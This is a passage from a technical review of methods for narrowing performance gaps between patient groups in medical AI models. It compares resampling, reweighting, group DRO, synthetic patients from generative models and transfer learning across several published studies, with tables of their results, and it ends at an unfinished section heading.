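Group DRO's lead comes from one dataset, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points. On the other three, it did about as well as balancing by group. Undersampling did surprisingly well, given how much data it discards. In one dataset, which shows birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, the smallest group has 56 images, so undersampling leaves only 224 of 4,795. Worst-group accuracy was still 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training. The networks had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, which probably helped them learn the task from so few images.

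Every method still needed some data with recorded attributes. Developers use a validation set, held back from training, to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Developers could not calculate worst-group accuracy across skin tones from a dermatology dataset that doesn't record skin tone.

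*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine alternatives to ordinary training on the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert datasets. The simplest was oversampling to equal group sizes. Others trained a separate model for each group, penalised differences in error rates between groups, or gave more weight to patients the model served poorly, as group DRO does. The models predicted pneumothorax, fracture or "no finding", and the researchers compared groups by race, sex and age.

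No method significantly outperformed simple balancing for the worst-served group on any metric. Just Train Twice and a similar method produced less accurate and less well calibrated models. Balancing sometimes beat ordinary training and separate models, mainly on AUROC. These results support balancing as an easy first choice, but it does not solve the problem, since all the models did much worse on older patients.

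### Oversampling fifteen people in heart MRI

Oversampling had its most striking success on heart scans. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline the heart's main chambers and the muscle of the left one. They deliberately chose an extreme mix for the training set, with 15 Black and 4,221 White people from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. They then tested the networks on 223 other Black and 469 other White people.

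The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives median scores, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Method | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 | 0.050 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.003 |
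| Reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 | 0.059 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 | 0.028 |

Oversampling almost closed the gap and barely reduced performance for White people, although it used scans from the same 15 Black people, each repeated about 281 times as often as each White person's. The researchers thought this might cause overfitting but saw no sign of it. Outlining a heart may suit oversampling unusually well, because each scan supplies thousands of labelled pixels, whereas a diagnosis supplies one label per patient.

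The failure of reweighting is harder to explain, because it also gave each Black person 281 times the weight of a White person. Lee and colleagues suggest that it shifted training away from White people's hearts, which may be harder to outline. But oversampling shifts the emphasis just as much, so this can't be the whole explanation. The weights may also have made training unstable. Only 15 of the 4,236 people were Black, so most training batches contain no Black people and barely change the model, while the rare batch that does contain one changes it enormously. Oversampling avoids this imbalance by putting Black people in every batch.

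An earlier study by the same group had traced most of the difference between Black and White people's scans to the area outside the heart. Cropping the images around the heart to reduce this difference raised the score from 0.846 to 0.888 for Black people and from 0.896 to 0.917 for White people, without any rebalancing.

### Copying the sick patients of one group

Double prioritised sampling repeats only patients who both belong to a small group and have the rarer outcome. Afrose, Song and colleagues introduced it in *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022) to predict deaths in intensive care and survival after cancer. Their intensive-care training set had 14,681 patients, of whom 13.5% died in hospital and 9.6% were Black. An ordinary model predicted 61% of all deaths but only 50% of those among Black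 patients.

To build a model for Black patients, for example, the procedure is:

1. Add copies of the Black patients who died, from one extra copy of each up to 19. With the original data, this gives 20 training sets.
2. Train a model on each.
3. Recalibrate each model on validation patients, without repeating any of them, and choose one cut-off for patients of all races. Among the three cut-offs with the best F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who die, take the one with the highest balanced accuracy.
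4. Take the three models with the highest balanced accuracy, and keep the one that best identifies deaths among Black patients without too many false alarms.
5. Use this model only for Black patients.

In predicting hospital deaths, the method raised sensitivity by a relative 6% to 38% in the groups that the ordinary model served poorly. In predicting which breast cancer patients would die within five years, it raised sensitivity for Asian patients from 0.62 to 0.78. Models built in the same way for Black and Hispanic patients reached only 0.55 and 0.58 on Asian patients, so the gain seems specific to the group. The ratio of the best-served group's sensitivity to the worst-served group's also fell by 15% to 24%, and in most comparisons it was lower than with eight standard sampling methods, including SMOTE.

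The results in intensive care were less consistent. The matching model was best for only three of six groups, and the model built for Black patients correctly predicted the most deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients. For patients under 30, sensitivity rose but balanced accuracy fell, because the model gave more false alarms.

Some of the gain probably comes from a lower effective threshold for flagging patients in the chosen group, because copying inflates their predicted risks and recalibrating on the whole population only partly corrects this. Giving more weight to all patients who died, regardless of race, barely changed the results for the small groups, apparently because recalibration and a new cut-off cancelled the effect. Giving more weight only to the deaths in the chosen group worked about as well as copying them.

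Afrose and colleagues compared double prioritised sampling with the obvious alternative of keeping the ordinary model and giving each group its own cut-off. Double prioritised sampling caught about 2.6 times as many deaths among Black patients. But they chose the group cut-offs by F1 score on small numbers of patients, and the resulting cut-offs were evidently strict. A fairer comparison would match the two approaches on false alarms. They acknowledge that their method corrects only for scarcity and assumes the data are equally noisy in every group.

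### Reweighting in postpartum depression

Researchers also commonly test reweighting on models that predict depression after childbirth. In 2021, Park and colleagues compared reweighting with leaving race out of the model and with penalizing unfair predictions. Gadhoumi and colleagues count this study among the successes.

*Preparing for the bedside* describes a health system's attempt to get such a model ready for use. The developers tried five corrections, three of which used the Kamiran–Calders weights to remove the link between being White and having a diagnosis. Removing the link is reasonable if, as they suspected, the recorded rates of depression reflected who received treatment more than who was ill. But the weights only make the recorded cases of non-White women count for more, so they can't identify the women whose depression nobody recorded.

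Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, predicted women's scores on screening questionnaires instead. In 19,430 patients, the models flagged women from racial and ethnic minorities more often and missed fewer of them, the opposite of the historical pattern, perhaps partly because of the choice of outcome. The models were not very accurate for anyone, with average AUROCs between 0.602 and 0.635.

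### Results across many datasets

A remedy that works on one dataset may fail on another, so *MEDFAIR* (2022) compared 11 algorithms, including ordinary training and resampling, on ten medical imaging datasets that ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The study trained more than 7,000 models, ranked the algorithms separately for each combination of dataset and patient characteristic, and checked whether any algorithm had a significantly better average rank than the others.

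None of the ten alternatives significantly outperformed ordinary training on the AUROC of the worst-served group, the gap between groups or overall AUROC. The same was true on a dataset other than the one used for training. Some methods ranked above ordinary training on the original dataset but below it on the new one.

The remedies may still have a modest benefit, which the usual significance test could easily miss. With 11 algorithms and about 20 combinations, an algorithm would have to rank more than three places higher on average for the difference to be significant. One method, which averages many versions of the model from the later part of training, consistently ranked first for overall and worst-group AUROC, but its lead was not significant either. It doesn't use information about patients' groups, and it sometimes widened the gap between groups by helping the better-served group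 more.

When the researchers trained ordinary models with various settings, the worst-served group did significantly better if they picked the model with the best AUROC for that group rather than the best overall AUROC. The loss in overall AUROC was not significant. Like Idrissi and colleagues' results, this suggests using scarce information about patients' groups to choose a model, even if the developer never uses it to rebalance the training data.

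*MEDFAIR* suggests that the remedies fail because each targets one cause of a gap, while real datasets usually have several. But in Idrissi and colleagues' datasets, one strong spurious link caused much of the error, and balancing both label and attribute removed that link. *MEDFAIR* balanced only the patient groups, which leaves any link between group and disease in place.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving model fairness in image-based computer-aided diagnosis*, tested oversampling on large collections of chest X-rays and eye images and found that it improved fairness in only some cases. Their own method, which changes the training goal to focus on pairs of patients that the model ranks in the wrong order, did better. Compared with ordinary training, it narrowed the gap between groups in 15 of 17 comparisons, usually by more than 35%. In one of the other two, detecting abnormal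 chest X-rays, the racial gap widened by 32%. AUROC fell by up to 2.5% for COVID-19 and rose by up to 2.3% for glaucoma.

### Levelling down

A narrower gap between groups may not help anyone. Suppose one model catches 85% of the sick patients in group A and 70% in group B, while another catches 68% in both. With 100 sick patients in each group, the second model has no gap but misses 64 people instead of 45, including 32 instead of 30 in group B. This is called levelling down, and a developer who judged the models only by the gap would choose the one that is worse for both groups.

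Zhang and colleagues observed this in chest X-rays when they penalised differences in error rates between groups. They started from a balanced model and gradually strengthened the penalty. A large enough penalty eliminated the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate, but AUROC fell substantially and calibration got worse. No penalty strength made the model better overall for any group, because false positives rose wherever sensitivity did.

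Oversampling can also level down, though usually less severely. Lee and colleagues tested their heart models on 84 patients at St Thomas' Hospital in London, with images cropped around an expert's outline of the heart. Oversampling reduced the gap between White and Black patients from 0.014 to 0.012, but the median score fell from 0.931 to 0.918 for White patients and from 0.916 to 0.906 for Black patients.

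To avoid rewarding levelling down, many researchers judge a model by its performance for the worst-served group. By this standard, known as minimax fairness, the first of the two invented models is better, because it catches 70% of group B's sick patients and the second catches only 68%. *MEDFAIR* argues that the right standard depends on the use. For diagnosis, the worst-served group's performance matters most, because catching one patient's disease takes nothing from another. When a model allocates a few intensive-care beds, a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another, so equal performance deserves more weight.

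### Fairness that does not carry over to other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four labels, four ways of grouping patients and six algorithms, including resampling and group DRO. They then tested the models on five other chest X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

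On MIMIC-CXR itself, the remedies often worked. An ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Resampling sometimes narrowed such gaps. Group DRO and a method that hides the patient's group from the model could nearly close them while keeping a similar overall AUROC.

This seems to contradict *MEDFAIR* because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues compared error rates at one cut-off, which can become more equal when a model only raises or lowers its scores for one group. *MEDFAIR* mainly compared the AUROC within each group, which such a shift leaves unchanged. But in Yang and colleagues' study, models for "no finding" with more equal error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration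 gap was −0.85 for age and −0.45 for combinations of sex and race.

Models with a high overall AUROC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to do well on the other datasets, but fairness transferred much less consistently. For fluid around the lungs, models with smaller gaps between age groups on MIMIC-CXR also had smaller gaps on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairest on MIMIC-CXR tended to be less fair on the other datasets. Of the 16 combinations of label and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three a weak positive one.

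A model that is fair at one hospital can become unfair at another if its error rate changes more for one group than for another. For example, an ordinary model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" had almost no gap between men and women in how often it called sick patients healthy. On MIMIC-CXR, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of about three points. Balancing the sexes in the training data would not necessarily prevent this, because the developer cannot know in advance which group's error rate will change more at a new hospital.

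The best predictor of a model's fairness on new datasets was how little information its internal representation contained about patients' groups. Choosing models by this measure led to smaller gaps on those datasets than choosing the models with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the six algorithms, the one that hides the patient's group did best. This is consistent with Jones and Glocker's proof that hiding the group cannot help if the test data have the same bias as the training data. The link between group and disease may be different at another hospital, where a model that relied on the old link will make new mistakes.

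In the London heart scans, the ordinary model scored 0.886 for White patients and 0.879 for Black patients on uncropped images, a gap too small to be significant in so few people. Oversampling did not narrow the gap, with scores of 0.885 and 0.872. Cropping helped more, this time with one network to locate the heart and a second to outline it. Adding oversampling to cropping helped a little further, and the scores rose to 0.928 and 0.920. The sample is too small to settle much, but cropping, which was aimed at the cause of the disparity, carried over to the new hospital better than oversampling alone.

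Yang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require external validation (testing a model on patients from elsewhere) for clinical AI.

### Thirty subgroups in intensive care

Balancing by race alone can still leave few patients in a group such as Black women on a particular kind of insurance. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) divided patients into 30 groups by ethnicity (five categories), sex (two) and insurance (three). They trained a model to predict death in intensive care on 17,883 stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital, and tested it on another 4,400. Patients died in 12.0% of the training stays and 11.2% of the test stays.

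The researchers compared an ordinary model with four variants. The first left out the patient's ethnicity, sex and insurance, the second reweighted the patients, the third only rescaled the predicted risks, and the fourth retrained the final part of the network on balanced data. To balance the data, they cut all 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance to the size of the smallest. They then replaced the network's output layer with a small new network and trained only that part on the balanced patients. They deliberately did not balance deaths, so each combination kept roughly its own death rate.

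This balancing discards most of the data. The smallest combination in the test set has nine patients. If the training set has similar proportions, its smallest combination has about 37, and the balanced set has only about 1,100 stays. The frozen part of the network had already trained on all 17,883 stays, so the model still learned something from the discarded ones.

Reweighting reduced the false-positive rate to nearly zero in every group, but the model missed most of the deaths in the ethnic groups. Median sensitivity in those groups fell to between about 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the other methods. Overall accuracy and AUROC still looked good, since a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 89% of the time.

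The contrast partly reflects the cut-off, which was a predicted risk of 50% for every model. At that cut-off, the ordinary model flagged roughly a third of all patients, but fewer than a third of those it flagged died, so its predicted risks must have been much too high. The reweighted model kept a good AUROC, so a lower cut-off would probably recover much of its sensitivity. The study shows that a reweighted model can perform very badly at a fixed cut-off while still ranking patients well by risk.

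Retraining on balanced data lowered the median false-positive rate in all three insurance groups, while sensitivity stayed at around 0.8 or higher. The false-positive rate fell from 0.31 to 0.23 for patients on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. It fell from 0.23 to 0.18 for patients on Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and by the same amount for everyone else.

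Averages for one characteristic hid large differences between the combinations. The table shows some of the larger ones after retraining on balanced data.

| Patients | Number in test | Deaths | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 71% | 22% |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 68% | 15% |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 78% | 23% |
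| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 94% | 12% |
| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 40% | 19% |
| Women of "Other" ethnicity, Medicare | 129 | 24 | 92% | 37% |
| Women of "Other" ethnicity, other insurance | 117 | 27 | 96% | 21% |

Sensitivity was 80% for Black patients as a whole, but the table shows 94% for one group of them and 40% for another. The 40% represents two correctly predicted deaths out of five, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%. The false-positive rates are based on more patients, because most patients survive. For patients of "Other" ethnicity, the overall false-positive rate was 28%, but it ranged from 21% to 37% across the four larger combinations.

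Overall sensitivity was also lower for White patients (75%) than for Black patients, although White patients made up about two-thirds of the test set, so scarcity cannot explain that gap. Sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100% across the 30 combinations, but with that many, some extreme results are likely by chance. Finer testing reveals more differences but makes each one less certain. The results also come from a single hospital.

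### Choosing which groups to balance

Balancing the wrong groups can be worse than not resampling. One of Idrissi and colleagues' datasets contains online comments labeled by whether they are toxic and whether they mention a group such as women or Muslims. Ordinary training to spot toxic comments gave a worst-group accuracy of 61.3%. Undersampling to balance toxic and harmless comments reduced it to 51.2%, while undersampling to balance all four combinations of the two labels raised it to 71.8%.

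Resampling also made predictions worse for some groups when Afrose and colleagues balanced outcomes across the whole population in their medical data. Undersampling improved predictions of hospital deaths for Asian patients but made them slightly worse for Black patients and those over 90. SMOTE slightly lowered sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian patients with breast cancer.

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) concludes that the choice of groups can "make or break" existing bias mitigation methods. It advises developers to look for the cause of a performance gap instead of applying a remedy to any group on which the model performs badly. For example, if a model performs worse on older patients because more of them have X-rays from a portable scanner, balancing the data by scanner would address the problem more directly than balancing by age.

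Dividing patients into finer groups is not always better, because each group contains fewer patients. Also balancing by whether patients died would have split Noman and colleagues' 30 combinations into as many as 60, some with hardly any patients to train on. Balancing only one characteristic at a time can cause problems too. Noman and colleagues cite a 2026 study of the same hospital's records in which correcting for race alone also affected results by gender, and vice versa.

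### A literature in which resampling always works

The results in Gadhoumi and colleagues' systematic review are much more favourable than those of the large comparisons. Ten of its 35 studies changed the training data, nine of them by resampling or reweighting, and all ten reported that it worked. Across all the remedies, 30 studies reported success, three reported failure and two found no effect.

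The reviewers recorded each study's own conclusion. The studies had no common definition of success or threshold for how much a gap had to shrink. None of the researchers asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction would matter in practice. Many studies measured fairness with general metrics such as AUROC and sensitivity, which the reviewers consider a weak basis for judging it.

All 35 studies analysed past records, and none tested a corrected model in live care. Even if correction reliably reduced a gap, it would still be unknown whether doctors act on the model's predictions and whether patients benefit. All but six studies took their data from the United States.

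The reviewers suspect publication bias, meaning that researchers are more likely to publish a remedy that worked than one that did not. The contrast with *MEDFAIR* supports this suspicion, because if resampling reliably closed gaps, it should have stood out when one team applied it to ten datasets and reported every result. The reviewers wanted to describe the field before foundation models became widespread, so they included only studies published up to November 2022. Their review therefore doesn't show how well resampling works with those models.

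## Synthetic patients for missing groups

Resampling can't help if a dataset has no sick patients from some group, because there are no records to repeat or reweight. Developers can instead fill the gap in the training data with synthetic patients made by a generative model, which learns what a type of image or record looks like and then produces new ones.

### How a generative model fills a gap

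Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Train a generative model on all the available images, together with each patient's diagnosis and, where useful, their group. Images without a diagnosis can also help, because the developer can leave that field blank.
2. Use the model to make images of the scarce combinations. Ktena and colleagues sampled each group equally often and kept each diagnosis as common as in the real data.
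3. Train the diagnostic model on a mixture of real and synthetic images, and choose the proportions by checking performance on validation patients.

Recent studies mostly use diffusion models. During training, the developer adds random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the noise. To produce a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the requested diagnosis and patient group. Earlier studies often used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones.

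Unlike copying or SMOTE, a generative model can produce combinations that are missing from the data. If the model has seen diseased retinas from light-skinned people and healthy retinas from dark-skinned people, it may be able to produce a diseased retina from a dark-skinned person. This works only if the disease looks much the same in both groups, because the model applies what it learned from the larger group to the smaller one.

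The method cannot supply signs of disease that occur only in the missing group. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of psoriasis, which is typically salmon pink on light skin but often greyish or violet on dark skin. A generator that had seen psoriasis only on light skin would probably put pink patches on dark skin. A diagnostic model trained on those images would then learn the wrong colour for dark skin.

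### Diseased retinas for a group that had none

Burlina, Joshi and colleagues tested an extreme case in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence Bias in Retinal Diagnostics* (2021), using a public collection of 88,692 retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that damages the retina. The collection did not include patients' ethnicity, so a clinician judged from 1,555 images whether each patient was likely to have lighter or darker skin, and a network then labeled the rest.

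The researchers then removed from the training data all darker-skinned patients with retinopathy serious enough to need a referral. This left 10,660 diseased and 5,330 healthy images from lighter-skinned people, and 5,330 healthy images from darker-skinned people. A model could therefore learn to treat a dark retina as a sign of health.

To fill the gap, they trained a generative adversarial network on the same images and produced about 120,000 synthetic retinas. They selected 10,660 that looked diseased and changed each one in small steps until it resembled a darker-skinned person's retina, while trying to keep the blood vessels and signs of disease the same. A second version started from darker retinas and added signs of disease. They also repeated healthy images until all four combinations were the same size.

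They tested the models on 400 real photographs, 100 from each combination. These came from the same collection, so this was not external validation.

| | Ordinary model | Diseased retinas made darker | Darker retinas made diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lighter skin | 73.0% | 78.5% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy, darker skin | 60.5% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Sensitivity, lighter skin | 85% | 74% | 78% |
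| Sensitivity, darker skin | 35% | 56% | 58% |
| False-positive rate, lighter skin | 39% | 17% | 34% |
| False-positive rate, darker skin | 14% | 14% | 15% |

Accuracy rose a lot for the weaker group, while for the stronger group it rose in one version and barely changed in the other. The second version reduced the accuracy gap from 12.5 points to 0.5, though with a margin of error of about nine points either way. But the model still missed 42% of the diseased eyes of darker-skinned people, compared with 22% for lighter-skinned people. Fewer false alarms for darker-skinned people offset this difference in the accuracy figures. Sensitivity for lighter-skinned people also fell by 7 to 11 points.

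On another 6,291 real images of diseased eyes from darker-skinned people, sensitivity rose from 38% to between 50% and 53%, a smaller gain than in the main test. Plain oversampling was impossible because the training data had no diseased images from this group to repeat. Burlina and colleagues did not report the simpler control of dropping the healthy images of darker-skinned people, which would also have stopped the model from associating dark retinas with health.

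They acknowledge the method's main limit. Some eye diseases may look different in people of Asian, European and African descent, and if so, only real images will capture the difference. Even in this experiment, the generator mostly changed the pigmentation and changed the blood vessels less, although their average width also differs between groups.

### Pathology, X-rays and skin images from other places

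Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested diffusion models on three kinds of image. Each test included real images from hospitals or countries that had supplied no labelled training data.

In pathology, the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, and the groups were hospitals, which stain tissue differently. The generator learned from labelled images and another 1.8 million unlabelled ones. Together with random colour changes, the synthetic images cut the accuracy gap between the training hospitals by 20 percentage points. At a new hospital, the combination made the model 48.5% more accurate, in relative terms, than training with neither. Random colour changes alone, which need far less computation, achieved most of that gain, and adding the synthetic images raised accuracy by only another 3.2%.

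For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 CheXpert images and tested on 17,723 NIH images that neither the generator nor the diagnostic model had seen. In relative terms, the average AUROC for five conditions rose by 5.2% on the NIH images, the gap between men and women shrank by 44.6%, and the gap between racial groups within CheXpert shrank by 31.7%.

Balancing the groups cannot explain the X-ray results, because the researchers gave the generator only the diagnoses, not the patients' sex or race. The best diagnostic model also trained on synthetic images alone. Ktena and colleagues suggest that diffusion models act as regularization, which discourages a model from memorising its training data. The improvement in fairness may therefore be a side effect of a better model.

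The skin experiment came closer to the problem of a missing group. The researchers cut the less common sex to at most 100 training images, then used synthetic images, balanced by sex, for 75% of the diagnostic model's training data. Sensitivity for three high-risk conditions, including melanoma, was 27.3% higher than the baseline on held-out US patients and 63.5% higher on Australian patients. The gap between the sexes on the Australian images was 7.5 times smaller. Since overall sensitivity rose while the gap shrank, sensitivity must have improved for the worse-served sex.

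Oversampling also improved sensitivity in the skin experiment but narrowed the gap only slightly. The comparison slightly favours the generator because it had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian and Colombian collections used for testing. A hospital could do the same with its own unlabelled images, but the result does not show how the method would work at a site whose images the generator was not trained on.

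### Synthetic hospital records

*Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence* (Theodorou, Danek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to hospital records with a method called *FairPlay*. It uses a language model trained on sequences of diagnoses and laboratory results, with each patient's group and outcome placed before the record. The developer finds the most common combination of group and outcome, then generates enough records to bring every other combination up to its size. In the invented dataset of 10,000 patients used earlier, the largest combination would be the 7,200 healthy patients in group A, so the developer would generate 5,400 sick patients for group A, and 6,300 healthy and 7,100 sick patients for group B.

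The researchers used five common algorithms to predict in-hospital deaths in two US databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, and tested the algorithms on real patients held out from the same databases. The table shows F1 scores when the researchers balanced only the numbers of deaths and survivals.

| Training data | eICU, average | MIMIC-IV, average | eICU, logistic regression | eICU, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
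| Original | 0.376 | 0.296 | 0.453 | 0.272 |
| Oversampling | 0.381 | 0.130 | 0.485 | 0.240 |
| Undersampling | 0.442 | 0.109 | 0.481 | 0.487 |
| SMOTE | 0.427 | 0.252 | 0.461 | 0.440 |
| FairPlay | 0.457 | 0.329 | 0.498 | 0.487 |

FairPlay had the best average on both databases, but more than half of its average gain over the original data came from random forests. On eICU, undersampling improved random forests just as much. For XGBoost, the best algorithm on the original eICU data, FairPlay raised the F1 score only from 0.490 to 0.513.

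When the researchers also balanced groups, the average F1 score rose for every group. On eICU, the ratio of the smaller age groups' F1 scores to the largest group's rose from 0.77 to 1.04, while oversampling raised it to 0.90 and undersampling to 0.96. The advantage was less consistent on MIMIC-IV, where the ratio for insurance groups rose from 0.91 to 0.92, while SMOTE raised it to 1.01.

AUROC did not improve, so the synthetic records did not help the models rank patients by risk. The F1 scores probably improved because balancing the outcomes raised the predicted risks, so more of the patients who died crossed the cut-off. Theodorou and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to adjust the cut-off. But as with resampling, someone would have to recalibrate the predictions before doctors could use them as risks.

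### Images chosen with doctors' help

Li and colleagues' FairGen starts with Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, and changes its training in three ways. It shows the generator rare combinations of group and disease more often, penalizes it for producing similar images for different classes, and trains it on pairs of synthetic images in which doctors have chosen the one that better shows the requested disease. For example, when the request was for a person over 75 with dementia, doctors rejected brain scans that lacked signs such as a shrunken cortex.

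The researchers used 2,150 skin images, 1,234 brain images from 150 people and about 14,000 chest X-rays. The table shows how much sensitivity differed by skin tone for the skin images, by age for the brain images and by sex for the chest X-rays. Smaller differences are better.

| Training images | Skin | Brain MRI | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 7.56 | 1.68 | 0.61 |
| With ordinary Stable Diffusion images | 8.19 | 1.87 | 0.43 |
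| With FairGen images | 2.70 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Ordinary synthetic images widened the gap for skin and brain scans, so adding images without correcting the generator can worsen fairness. FairGen narrowed all three gaps, though ordinary Stable Diffusion images did slightly better on chest X-rays. On that task, FairGen raised the AUROC for men, the weaker group, from 0.71 to 0.74, closer to the 0.76 for women. Li and colleagues attribute most of the fairness gain to improvement in the weaker group.

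FairGen's gains may not come from the synthetic images alone. When training the diagnostic model, it also gives more weight to whichever group that model currently predicts worst. Li and colleagues compared FairGen with other generators but did not report a comparison with plain oversampling of the real images. On three outside datasets, FairGen improved some fairness measures but not all. The outside brain dataset had no dementia diagnoses, so the model there predicted people's age group instead.

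### Objections to synthetic patients

A generator learns from the same skewed data as the diagnostic model. Developers can request more images of a scarce group, but the generator may make them badly because it has seen few real ones. In Li and colleagues' skin experiment, the quality of images from ordinary Stable Diffusion, measured by how closely their features matched those of real images, varied greatly between skin tones. FairGen reduced the variance in this measure between groups from 862 to 317, which is a large improvement but leaves a substantial difference.

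A generator may also fail to reproduce some of the requested patient characteristics. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, trained one to make chest CT images of people with and without COVID-19. Separate classifiers recognised the requested diagnosis almost perfectly and the requested sex about 85% of the time. But they recognised the requested age band, one of five, only 33% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A training set balanced by requested age may therefore be much less balanced by the ages that the images show.

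Generators also reproduce label bias. If doctors have missed the disease in many patients from one group, the generator learns to treat images with signs of disease as "healthy" for that group and produces more of them. Using doctors' preferences, as FairGen does, can correct some of this when the signs are visible, but it helps less when the diagnosis depends on something the image does not show.

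Clinicians can also check the images, but these checks have been small. Three dermatologists each rated 488 of Ktena and colleagues' synthetic skin images and found only half of them good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis was correct 56% of the time, compared with 54% for other dermatologists looking at real images. The researchers chose the images by disease, so the check provides little evidence about image quality for people with dark skin.

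Li and colleagues asked experts to choose between a real and a synthetic image in 20 pairs of each image type. The experts preferred the synthetic one in 85% of skin pairs, 55% of chest X-ray pairs and 25% of brain pairs. A synthetic image that experts prefer to a real one may be too typical, with clearer signs of disease than most patients have.

Filtering the images with a classifier has a similar weakness. Burlina and colleagues selected diseased synthetic retinas with their ordinary diagnostic model, whose training data included no real diseased retinas from darker-skinned people. Such a filter can remove images that look wrong for the large group but cannot detect signs specific to the missing group.

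Even good synthetic images do not always narrow performance gaps between patient groups. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) compared models with and without pre-training on synthetic chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the AUROC gap between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race fell from 0.051 to 0.038, though the margins of error overlapped. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap stayed at 0.149.

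The order of training may also matter. Ibrahim and colleagues made 40,000 synthetic CT slices, with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age band and diagnosis. They scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Training data | Average of ten groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| All real slices mixed with 40,000 synthetic ones | 0.85 | 0.33 |
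| 40,000 synthetic slices first, then 585 real ones | 0.83 | 0.52 |

When the researchers mixed the synthetic slices with only 500 real ones, the model did worse than one trained on all the real data. Training on the synthetic slices first and the real ones afterwards avoided this problem. Balanced synthetic slices also gave scores about 0.12 higher than synthetic slices with the same skew as the real data. But the generator had trained on 62,829 other real slices, so the method needed far more than 585 real ones. The test images also appear to come from the same patients as those slices, which would make the synthetic data look more useful than it would be for new patients.

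## Transfer learning from the large group to the small one

Ibrahim and colleagues got their best result for the worst-served group by training a model on synthetic scans and then on real ones. Transfer learning between patient groups also trains a model in two stages, first on the large group and then on the small one, but it uses real patient data in both.

### Three ways to train on two groups

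A developer with data on many patients from one group and few from another has three main options, which Gao and Cui call mixture, independent and transfer learning.

- One shared model. The developer pools all the patients, as in ordinary training. The small group benefits from the large group's data, but where the two differ, the model mostly follows the large group.
- A separate model for each group. Each model can fit its own group, but the small group's model has only that group's patients to learn from.
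- An adapted model. The developer trains a model on the large group and adjusts a copy of it using the small group's patients. The large group keeps the original.

Researchers often also test the large group's model on the small group without changing it, to see how much the adaptation adds.

### How a developer adapts a model

The usual procedure for a neural network has four steps.

1. Train the network on the large group. In Gao and Cui's cancer experiments, it took in about 200 gene or protein measurements, passed them through layers of 128 and 64 units, and estimated whether the patient would survive, or stay free of the disease, beyond a set time.
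2. Decide which layers may change. Early layers tend to pick out general features and later ones tend to be specific to the task, so a developer may freeze the early layers. The small group's patients then have fewer parameters to adjust, which reduces overfitting.
3. Continue training on the small group, in smaller steps. Gao and Cui cut the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model, from 0.01 to 0.002. This keeps the model close to what it learned from the large group.
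4. Test the result on patients from the small group who took no part in the training.

Gao and Cui also tried two other methods. In one, the network first learned to reconstruct patients' measurements from corrupted copies. This step doesn't require outcome labels, so it could use data from patients in both groups. The researchers then added an output layer and fine-tuned the network on the small group.

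The other method aligns the two groups' latent representations. During training, one penalty pulls together the representations of patients from different groups who had the same outcome. A second penalty pushes apart the representations of patients from different groups who had different outcomes, until they are a set distance from each other. A rule learned mostly from the large group should then also work for the small one.

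### What the small group can correct

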